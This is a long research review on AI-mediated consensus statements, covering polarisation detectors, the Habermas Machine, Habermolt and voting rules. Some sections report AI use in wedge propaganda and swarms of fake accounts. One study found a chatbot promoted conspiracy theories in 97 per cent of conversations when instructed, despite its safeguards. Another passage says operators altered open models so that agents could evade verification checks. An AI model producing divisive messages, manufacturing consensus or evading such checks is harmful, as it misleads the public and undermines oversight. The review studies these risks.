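Some of the labels would steer a generator away from things that a divided group may need to say. The labellers marked the sentence "Satellite images confirm civilian massacres in towns during Russian military occupation" as polarised, along with a headline about Black police officers who won $16 million after a white colleague's racial comments. One model that Naseem and colleagues tested classified the headline as unpolarised because it merely reported an incident, but this counts as an error under the official label. People writing a joint statement after a war might have to mention a massacre, even if the sentence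 is scored as polarised.

Detectors can also miss real hostility. The system built by Kadasi and colleagues often failed to catch sarcasm and political shorthand, such as "They are now the deep state". A model trained to get past such a detector would probably learn to write subtler hostility.

Hostility can fall without agreement increasing. In the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, hostility fell while the two sides moved slightly further apart.

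*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) suggests a positive goal instead, which is to build systems that increase understanding and trust across divides. It explicitly does not aim to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things. In its simplest example, a social media feed ranks posts by whether people in both parties liked them, so a bland post that nobody likes gets no credit for being harmless. This approach requires somebody to collect, or at least predict, the reactions of real people on each side.

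### Divisive messages since GPT-3

Researchers were testing language models on divisive writing before most people had heard of such models. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was then new, and access to it was restricted. The tasks included repeating a theme in varied short messages, rewriting news from a new perspective and inventing material for conspiracy theories.

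The most relevant task was "narrative wedging", sending messages to members of a particular race, religion or other group to provoke them into some action or to deepen divisions. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible wedge messages in minutes. The model also used stereotypes and racist language. For a separate persuasion task, a CSET survey found that the share of readers opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. However, the survey measured opinions on a policy, and the credibility of the wedge messages does not yet show that they would divide the groups who read them.

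*LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, a later paper by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 participants on subjects such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Model-written messages changed attitudes about as much as messages by ordinary people. The effects were fairly small, and Walsh reports that they were strongest among readers who already supported the policy. A message that strengthens supporters' views and barely changes opponents' views increases ideological polarisation, even if it is polite and accurate. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, worried that someone might flood social media with wedge messages during the 2026 American elections.

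Real campaigns have adopted the technology. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began to use AI. The site then published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis company Graphika, found that AI had changed the speed and scale of such campaigns, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

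There is much less evidence of an effect on the public. The data centre campaign joined an argument that was already heated, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that it does not appear to have worked. OpenAI considers the campaign significant because the operators were testing narratives, and does not suggest that they shifted opinion. DiResta's broader analysis of such operations, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), also treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

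### Manufactured consensus

A propagandist can also fake agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms", large sets of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. These accounts could plant the same story in communities that rarely talk to each other, then like and repeat it until it seems to have support from both parties.

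Posting from many fake accounts might work because people take their cues from what others seem to believe, often more than from evidence. A hundred accounts run by one operator should count as one opinion, not a hundred independent ones. Readers who can't tell that the accounts share an operator will give the apparent consensus far too much weight, and may repeat it themselves.

The same fake accounts that post unifying text could also post divisive text, giving each community a different version of events to keep them apart. For this reason, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination, which they can do without having to judge what is true. In 2021, CSET similarly recommended going after fake accounts rather than trying to work out whether a machine wrote the text.

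People dispute how much of this is already happening. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expected teams of people and AI to come first. A month earlier the New York Times had reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel were using AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the Israeli company IntelEye operated about 1,000 of them, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye says this was defensive research and that the agents were not very successful. Whether such networks count as swarms depends on how far they coordinate and adapt without human help, but real operations have clearly moved closer to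 the swarms described in the warnings.

Past experience is a reason for some caution about the effects of divisive and fake text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 campaign, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They predict that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators.

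In a small experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds to settle on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, but the results suggest that this reluctance weakens when agents make up a large share of the group.

False consensus can also mislead people who never see the posts. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers may mistake fabricated agreement among the minority who are online for national opinion, and that it may then spread further through radio and conversation.

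### Reversing the objective

Many methods for writing unifying text rely on predicting how each camp will respond, and the same predictions can be used to find divisive text. The gap between the two camps' approval rates is 1 for statement X and about 0.17 for statement Y, so a system that can find Y can also recognise X as the divisive one. Choosing the draft with the lowest bridging score would be less reliable, because gibberish that everybody rejects also scores 0. Ovadya and Thorburn's feed puts the most divisive post at the bottom, so anyone can find it by looking there.

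Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when someone reverses the instruction. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the experiment with OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, which had 814 participants, belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Chance could explain the difference in size between the two effects. The model's built-in safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to do so.

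These results are about belief in conspiracies, so they support the point about unifying text only by analogy. A more direct test would use a text that stresses the differences between two groups, as one experiment on shared identity did.

Costello and colleagues also found that an instruction to use only accurate information cut the harmful effect to the 4.55 points mentioned earlier, while the chatbot that argued against conspiracies still lowered belief by about 11 points. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered participants' belief to slightly below where it had started.

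An operator can get around these protections by choosing a model that doesn't refuse, or by downloading an open-source one and modifying it. American officials cited by The Jerusalem Post say that developers altered such models for the recent campaigns so that the agents could evade checks meant to verify users and prevent manipulation of online debate. Insisting on accuracy would also do little to prevent the use of true statements chosen to inflame.

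Well-meaning people also cannot simply answer a divisive swarm with a unifying one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that social media tends to reward outrage and fear over civil messages, and that honest groups cannot make up the difference with impersonation or deception. A small group with a mediator is better protected, because its members read the statement and can reject it.

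## Training a model to write statements a divided group will endorse

Google DeepMind has built two systems that mediate for small groups. In both, a handful of strangers in Britain each wrote a paragraph on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement for the group to judge. Bakker and colleagues built the first in 2022. The second, the Habermas Machine, followed in 2024 and is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

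Each participant wrote to the system in private and never spoke to the others. The system then made a proposal to the whole group. Human mediators sometimes work this way in what they call caucus mediation, meeting each person separately before suggesting terms.

### From separate opinions to one statement

Bakker and colleagues first assembled questions on which reasonable people disagree. They wrote 152 by hand, had a language model generate 3,500 more in the same style, and removed any that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to provoke extremist replies, which left 2,922. They kept about 600 of these out of training, half on topics the training questions didn't cover.

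Groups had four or five members, all from a crowdsourcing website. Each member had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words, and the researchers disabled pasting so that people would give their own views. The finished system then worked in four steps:

1. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), took in the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
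2. A reward model took in the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how far that member would agree. For a group of five, this meant 80 separate predictions.
3. The system averaged the predictions for each candidate and kept the candidate with the highest average.
4. The members rated that statement from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for the quality of the writing.

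The reward model makes each prediction from one person's opinion, without information about the rest of the group. The same model can therefore be used for any group, and a designer can change the formula that combines the predictions without retraining anything.

Nobody had a collection of good consensus statements to train the system on, so Bakker and colleagues began with a prompt about a citizens' jury. It listed the opinions, mentioned "a good debate" and stopped just before the jury's conclusion, which a model built to continue texts would then supply. Participants rated the resulting statements. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the ones that participants thought well written, whether or not participants agreed with them, so that the candidates would take a variety of positions.

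The researchers used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. When a participant rated one statement well above another, the two became a training pair, and the model learned to predict which one that person preferred. The researchers then repeated the cycle with new participants. By the end, they had trained the reward model on 10,434 pairs.

Bakker and colleagues randomly picked one example from the divisive questions with three opinions: "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people. The third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools and parks.

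The system generated a statement that the present speed limits were appropriate. The statement also included recommendations for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more education about how driving too fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement includes something from each participant. But it drops the second participant's demand and uses the reasons for it to support a milder remedy. The first participant had also asked for some limits to be lowered, so two of the three wanted a reduction of some kind, and the statement contains none. All three might still have accepted it, but someone who read only the statement would misunderstand what the group thought.

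### How the groups rated the statements

The researchers compared the full system with two versions of Chinchilla that had no extra training. One received only the prompt about the jury, and the other also received three worked examples. Excluding ties, the group's average agreement was higher with the full system's statements in more than 70 per cent of the comparisons with each version. The results were similar on unfamiliar topics and when the researchers compared the lowest rating in each group instead of the average.

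In another experiment, participants rated three of the system's statements alongside the other group members' opinions. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on unfamiliar topics. This is weaker evidence of skill at mediation than it may seem, because the participants had written their opinions to explain what they thought, not to win the others over.

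Win rates also don't measure whether anybody agreed with the winning statement. To measure agreement, Bakker and colleagues looked at the rounds, about half of the total, in which members had started on different sides. They counted how often a system produced a statement with unanimous support, meaning that every member at least somewhat agreed, and how many statements divided the group less than the original proposal had.

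| System | Divided rounds with unanimous support | Statements less divisive than the original proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Prompt with three examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned, one candidate | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 candidates | 40.8% | 65.6% |

The full system did best, but a model given only a prompt also united about a third of the divided groups. One likely reason is that people had divided over a blunt sentence, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and a paragraph with a few qualifications is easier to accept. The calculation also omits neutral ratings, so some of the "unanimous" groups may have included a member who neither agreed nor disagreed.

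Fine-tuning alone did not raise the rate of unanimity. The gain of about nine points came from choosing among 16 candidate statements, though each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

The statements seem to have been tailored to the people whose opinions went into them. In the earlier test with withheld opinions, agreement dropped by 0.47 points among the excluded members, which is good evidence that the system did not do well just by writing sensible things that almost anybody would like. The choice of social welfare function made no reliable difference.

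Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the full system's statements. Those statements were also rated higher for quality, so part of the advantage may be better prose. The sample may also have been unusually easy to unite, since people who use the same crowdsourcing website could be more alike than the general public. The researchers also excluded about three in ten participants from the evaluation data because their two ratings of the same statement differed too much.

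Model size mattered less than one might expect. A fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter models about 75 per cent of the time, and lost to the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model only 59 per cent of the time. The small model had an advantage, though, because it learned from data that the researchers had collected with the large one.

### The Habermas Machine's two kinds of election

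Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a paper in the journal *Science*, replaced the averaged ratings with a vote and gave the group a chance to object. They again used Chinchilla to write the statements, with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member, usually one of five, wrote a private opinion. The average length was 65 words.
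2. The machine wrote 16 candidate statements and held a simulated election. The reward model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the Schulze rule turned the predicted rankings into a winner. The machine repeated this to produce several winners.
3. The members ranked these winners themselves, and the same rule picked one.
4. Each member wrote a private critique of it.
5. The machine used the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to write revised statements, again holding simulated elections. The members ranked the results.
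6. In a final vote, each member chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

Members therefore voted only on statements that had already won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports that they ranked four statements, and that the machine infers people's preferences over the candidate statements instead of asking for them.

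The reward model's accuracy is therefore a matter of fairness. In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues compare using a model whose predictions are less accurate for some people to holding an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot. They worry in particular about people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest, among other things, showing members the predictions so that members can correct them. They also acknowledge that the machine did nothing to make the candidate statements varied beyond checking that no two were identical.

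*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the website LessWrong, describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the participants had suggested. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still disagreed.

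The proposal about turnout was arguably good mediation, since an outsider can often see a compromise that the parties have missed. But the machine was doing more than summarising. A group that endorses such a statement is partly accepting a new idea from a computer, as well as discovering what its members had in common.

### Who the human mediators were

In the best-known result, groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This comparison involved 439 people. The paper's abstract attributes the result to all 5,734 participants, but that total covers a series of experiments and includes the 2,473 people who supplied training data.

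The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators came from the same crowdsourcing website as the other participants. They received some training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These bonuses could raise their pay by about half. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. Neither went through a critique round.

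The members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated them as better written. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. However, members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

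An outside panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the panel's ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This is a fairly weak test of mediation. The mediators were motivated novices who wrote a single draft, while a professional would normally ask questions, test possible terms and revise them after hearing objections. The machine's 56 to 44 lead over novices is little evidence of how it would fare against a professional. Tessler and colleagues themselves call the mediators "nonprofessional" and put more weight on speed and scale, since the machine needed seconds and people needed several minutes.

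The human mediators also brought members' positions together about as well as the machine did, according to the LessWrong explainer. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won. They suggest that the benefit may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever writes the statements.

### Which parts of the machine mattered

The researchers tested which components were responsible for the results by removing parts of the machine, a method called ablation, in experiments with 1,692 people in 349 groups. According to the later essay, the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly. This fits the 2022 results, in which fine-tuning without selection did not increase unanimity.

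The election depends on good predictions, which came from training on people's actual rankings. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, to predict the rankings from a prompt alone. According to the explainer, it did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the result does not show whether a current model would still need the special training.

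The critiques helped as well. In the final vote, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. That could be because people tend to value something more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote critiques. The machine revised some statements using the critiques and others without them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

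### Whether groups became less divided

Members also rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A three-to-two split scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. A group counted as unanimous if everyone was on the same side of the question, though some may have held the view much more strongly than others.

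To test whether people would have converged just from seeing what the others thought, the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions with no mediator. Their groups' scores did not change. This control is useful, but these participants also skipped the critique round, so they spent less effort on each question. Groups with human mediators had no critique round either and still converged, which makes it less likely that the critiques explain the whole difference.

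The members' own accounts are more mixed. In 60.3 per cent of rounds they reported no change in their view, and in 30.1 per cent they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some people apparently found that the machine's statement expressed their existing view better than their own words had, or was broad enough to include it.

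People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the positions the others had started with. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement helps people to change their views. The reverse is also possible, since people who are already moving towards the group's view will probably like its statement more.

These findings concern ideological polarisation within very small groups, not affective polarisation. Participants rated their positions a second time at the end of the same session, which was too soon to show whether the changes lasted.

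### Majorities and minorities

A model trained to write statements that a group will endorse may favor the majority, because that is often the easiest way to win a vote. Tessler and colleagues therefore measured how much each side's opinions influenced the statements.

The researchers used a sentence encoder, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They encoded a sentence in favour of each proposal and a sentence against it, and drew a line between the two. Any opinion or group statement then had a position along the line, so they could work out what mixture of minority and majority opinions best matched the position of the group's statement.

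On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the minority's opinions were at 0 on the line and the majority's at 1, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The critiques moved the text towards the minority's opinions, but it stayed closer to the majority's.

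The measure is rough. The positions it gave members' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the members' own ratings, so they accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. It also measures which side a text leans towards, not whether the text gives the minority's reasons. The speed-limit statement keeps somebody's reasons but drops their demand, and a single number cannot distinguish that from a text that keeps the demand but drops the reasons.

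Opinion drifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the minority had more than its share of influence over the revised wording. The majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups with more majority-leaning statements drifted further. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation for the drift, that the machine had just repeated the majority's case.

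### A sample that resembled the country

For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, found 200 participants who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Only these 200 were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI tools for deliberation, describes all 5,734 participants as one.

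The main results held up, with members endorsing the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had and their groups becoming less divided to a similar degree. This is reassuring about age and class but less informative about hostile political camps, because the organisers did not include party or past votes among the characteristics they matched, and nobody sorted the groups to put opponents together.

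Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In an exploratory analysis, they found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, and views on Brexit did not move.

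Groups could have moved in the same direction because deliberation leads people to similar conclusions, as Habermas hoped, or because the model was nudging them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved more when the machine's statements leaned further to one side. They found no statistically significant relationship, but the estimate was slightly positive and too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. The assembly also had no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that began with a mistaken belief could have ended up united behind it.

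### Follow-ups and real-world use

Nobody outside Google DeepMind appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with human participants. Most follow-up work replaces some or all of the participants with language models.

Blair and Larson ran a version of the Habermas Machine on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and varied the number of candidate statements. More candidates should help if the machine's performance depends mostly on selection, but they found no clear improvement. On their main measure, where lower is better, the machine scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty. That measure uses language models to stand in for the group's members, and no person rated the statements. The result is therefore a reason to test the selection step again, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

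A more general concern with simulated participants is that they may agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a language model that started from that person's answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the comparisons that treated people and models most alike. Political disputes differ from logic puzzles, but much of a mediator's apparent success with simulated citizens may come from how readily they agree.

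*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a public successor, a website of the same name. Bakker is one of the site's developers. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion for them, propose group statements and rank everybody else's. The site uses the Schulze rule to choose the winning statement, and repeats the process whenever somebody joins or changes something. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

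The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, but there were only 33 of these. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the model's habits rather than the agent's information about its user.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method best represented the agents' views, while a single request for a specific statement produced the text a policymaker could most easily act on. They conclude that designers must trade one quality against the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* acknowledges that the process tends towards bland statements.

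The size of this trade-off depends heavily on the judge. Both judges compared each method's statement with one produced by an ordinary request for a group statement. The judge from OpenAI rated the specific statement more representative only 26 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for the site's method. For the judge from Anthropic, the figures were 87 and 93 per cent, a much smaller gap. Ten deliberations with no human ratings are not enough to tell which judge was more accurate.

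Habermolt also loses most of the protection that comes from people reading what is written in their name. Users can correct their agent at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a site-hosted agent had ever revised an opinion. The Habermas Machine's participants at least wrote their own opinions and voted, but Palomo Hernández (2025) still objects, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the system gives humans a secondary role.

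Governments have begun to try related tools. Edinger's *Washington DC will pilot AI* reports that the city is working with research groups at MIT and Stanford on deliberation.io, a tool meant to support large-scale discussion among residents. The DeepMind results are not evidence that deliberation.io works, because it is a separate tool. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders described earlier faced a much harder dispute than any in the DeepMind experiments, and their joint statements drew on votes that participants had actually cast.

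Larger groups would need a different procedure. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal still needs testing, and a statement built from successive compromises might differ greatly from what anyone originally wrote.

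People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not examine AI-written statements. The DeepMind participants knew that an algorithm was writing their statements and still endorsed them. But they had signed up for paid online research, and a public consultation would also need people who are reluctant to take part.

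## Prompting a model and choosing among many candidate statements

The unmodified model in the 2022 experiments could only continue a text, but with just a prompt it produced a statement with unanimous support in about a third of divided groups. Current chatbots follow instructions, so anyone can ask one for a compromise and get a fluent answer within seconds. They can also ask for twenty answers and keep the best, but it is hard to work out which is best without first collecting thousands of ratings to train a reward model.

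Similarity to people's opinions is a poor guide for choosing among candidate statements. *Self-Agreement* (Ding and Ito, 2023) had GPT-3 make up several opinions on a question and write candidate agreements, then kept the candidate closest in meaning to all the opinions taken together. When the question was which country has the top development indicators, one opinion named India, another China and a third the United States. GPT-3's "agreement" was that all three are countries with top indicators. That text resembles every opinion but does not resolve their disagreement. A better method would use information about which statements people prefer.

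### Voting rules and prompted models on the same task

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules with prompted models using simulated voters. They took 100 invented Americans at a time from a set of 815 adult profiles, which give details such as age, job, religion and politics. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each person's point of view. It then ranked all 100 statements as each person might, by repeatedly picking the ten best and ten worst of those that remained. (When a model has to rank 100 statements in one go, it often just returns them in the order it received them.)

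Each method then chose a winner using only 20 random voters and 20 random statements. Chooi and colleagues scored the winner by its critical epsilon among all 100 voters and 100 statements, where zero means that no coalition can block it. They repeated this 40 times for the topic of abortion.

The best voting rule was veto by consumption. All the voters wear away their least favourite statement at the same speed, moving on to their next least favourite when it is gone, and the last statement left wins. The other rules included the Schulze rule from the Habermas Machine and plurality, which picks the statement that the most voters rank first. The prompted models wrote a new statement instead of choosing one of the 20, and they received different amounts of information. The table shows average critical epsilons, with a random statement for comparison.

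| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in elections | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | not reported |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 | not reported |
| Model with the topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0200 | 0.2775 |
| Model with the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0238 | 0.2313 |
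| Model with the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0095 | 0.1980 |
| Model with descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0105 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 | 0.1751 |

On abortion, a model given the topic but no information about the voters did about as well as a Schulze election among 20 of them. But the Schulze rule had the better average on all five other topics, and on trust in elections this model did worse than a random statement. Veto by consumption beat every prompted model on every topic.

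Plurality did worse than chance on all six topics. With 20 statements on the ballot, a statement can win with a few first-place votes even if everyone else strongly dislikes it. On abortion, three-quarters of the Schulze rule's winners had a critical epsilon below 0.01, but in its worst runs the value reached about 0.14.

Most of the scores in the first three columns are low, probably in part because the candidate statements were mild. Chooi and colleagues had asked each simulated voter for a "bridging statement" that looked for common ground rather than a blunt opinion. A pool of real demands would be a harder test. They also checked the voting rules on rankings by real people, including those from Eurovision votes, Polish local elections and the Habermas Machine's participants. The rules came out in the same order, but this check did not include the prompted models.

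### When the group does not resemble the country

The most serious failure, shown in the last column of the table, came when Chooi and colleagues repeated the experiment with voters whose profiles contained words such as "conservative", "traditional" or "family values". On abortion, the topic-only model's average critical epsilon rose from 0.0103 to 0.2775. A statement would get roughly that score if 60 per cent of the voters preferred the same 68 per cent of the pool to it. The model never got below 0.01 in 40 attempts, whereas veto by consumption did so nine times out of ten.

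A random statement averaged 0.1751. Chooi and colleagues report identical random figures for progressive voters, so these figures may not be specific to conservatives. For a fairer baseline, they took a statement from outside the pool and inserted it into the rankings the same way as the model's. It averaged 0.1360. The topic-only model did worse than both baselines.

It did far better with progressive voters, averaging 0.0185 on abortion, compared with 0.2205 for a random outside statement. The model's middle ground on abortion therefore seems much closer to what progressives would accept. Some of this asymmetry may come from how GPT-5 mini, which simulated the voters, portrays conservatives.

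Chooi and colleagues had expected problems, because developers train chatbots to suit the general population. The prompt was for "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives", which probably made the problems worse, since a group of conservatives may not want a position in the middle of the national debate.

The topic-only model's prompt did not indicate that the voters were conservative, so the versions with more information are a fairer test. Adding 20 of the group's own statements helped only a little. Adding descriptions of the voters helped most, but the average was still 0.1065, about 80 times that of veto by consumption. The results depend heavily on the topic, though. On healthcare, even the topic-only model scored only 0.0050 with conservative voters.

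Extra information can also make the model's choice worse. In another test, the model had to pick one of the 100 existing statements on abortion for a mixed population. Its score worsened from 0.0013 when it received only the statements to 0.0593 when it also received the rankings of 20 voters, which is hardly better than picking at random. A voting rule is better suited to combining rankings.

Longer descriptions don't necessarily help either. On Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users, Low and colleagues found that agents with longer notes about a user did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a statement for a church or a trade union branch would do better to get several drafts and let members strike out the ones they can't accept.

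### Striking out statements until one is left

Chooi and colleagues extend the elimination procedure described earlier to populations too large to poll and models that can write endless statements. The model writes a batch of statements, and people picked at random take turns striking out their least favourite until one is left.

For the same reason as before, no coalition of the people who took part can block the surviving statement using statements from the batch. The algorithm relies on random sampling to protect people who never took part as well, and to account for statements the model could have written but didn't. If a statement is bad for the whole population, some coalition can block it using a set of better statements. A large random sample will contain that coalition and those better statements in nearly the same proportions, so the coalition's members in the sample can also block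 the statement and keep it from surviving.

The sample needed does not grow with the population, so the same number of people would do for a town or a country. But it grows quickly as the organiser asks for more precision. Let ε be the critical epsilon that the organiser will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The model will have produced at least one good enough statement, with probability 1 − δ, after

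ln(1/δ) ÷ ε

attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the algorithm to *find* a good enough statement, the proof requires

(8/ε²) × ln[ (32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ)) ]

statements, and one fewer act of striking out. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, about 30 statements are enough to include a good one, while the guarantee for finding it takes nearly 10,800.

The earlier example of a population split evenly between statements P and Q explains the gap. Only the statement that the model writes more often is safe from a veto, and the model might write P 51 per cent of the time or 49 per cent. A handful of attempts will almost certainly include both statements, but the organiser must still work out which one the model writes more often. This is like telling a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49 per cent. That takes thousands of tosses, and halving the difference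 roughly quadruples the number. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid needing this many attempts in the worst case.

Nobody will read 10,800 statements to name the worst, but real cases are rarely so finely balanced, and the experiments did very well with 20 statements and 20 voters. People also find it easier to compare two statements than to search a long list. With 20 statements, the first person can find their least favourite in 19 comparisons, each time keeping the worse statement to compare with the next. The second person needs 18, and so on, so 19 people make 190 comparisons in total, or ten each on average, which is practical for a real group.

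### Searching word by word

All these methods evaluate finished statements. Blair and Larson instead try to make a statement fair as it is being written, by choosing each word with the worst-off member in mind.

A language model represents each member and has that member's opinion in its prompt. Suppose a draft so far reads "The council should", and the next word could be "ban" or "limit". Ann's model gives "ban" a probability of 0.6 and "limit" 0.3, while Ben's gives them 0.02 and 0.4. The lower probability is 0.02 for "ban" and 0.3 for "limit", so the search favours "limit". For a whole draft, the search multiplies the probabilities that each member's model gives to the successive words, and looks for the draft whose lowest product across members is highest.

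There are too many possible texts to check them all, so the search covers only some of them. One version, called beam search, keeps the four most promising partial drafts after each word and drops the rest. The other looks a few words ahead before choosing the next one. A search that considers only the next word may keep choosing noncommittal words. A contentious opening can become an acceptable sentence once a qualification follows, but such a search would reject the opening before reaching the qualification.

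Blair and Larson score a statement by its perplexity for the member whose model finds it least likely:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p over the words )

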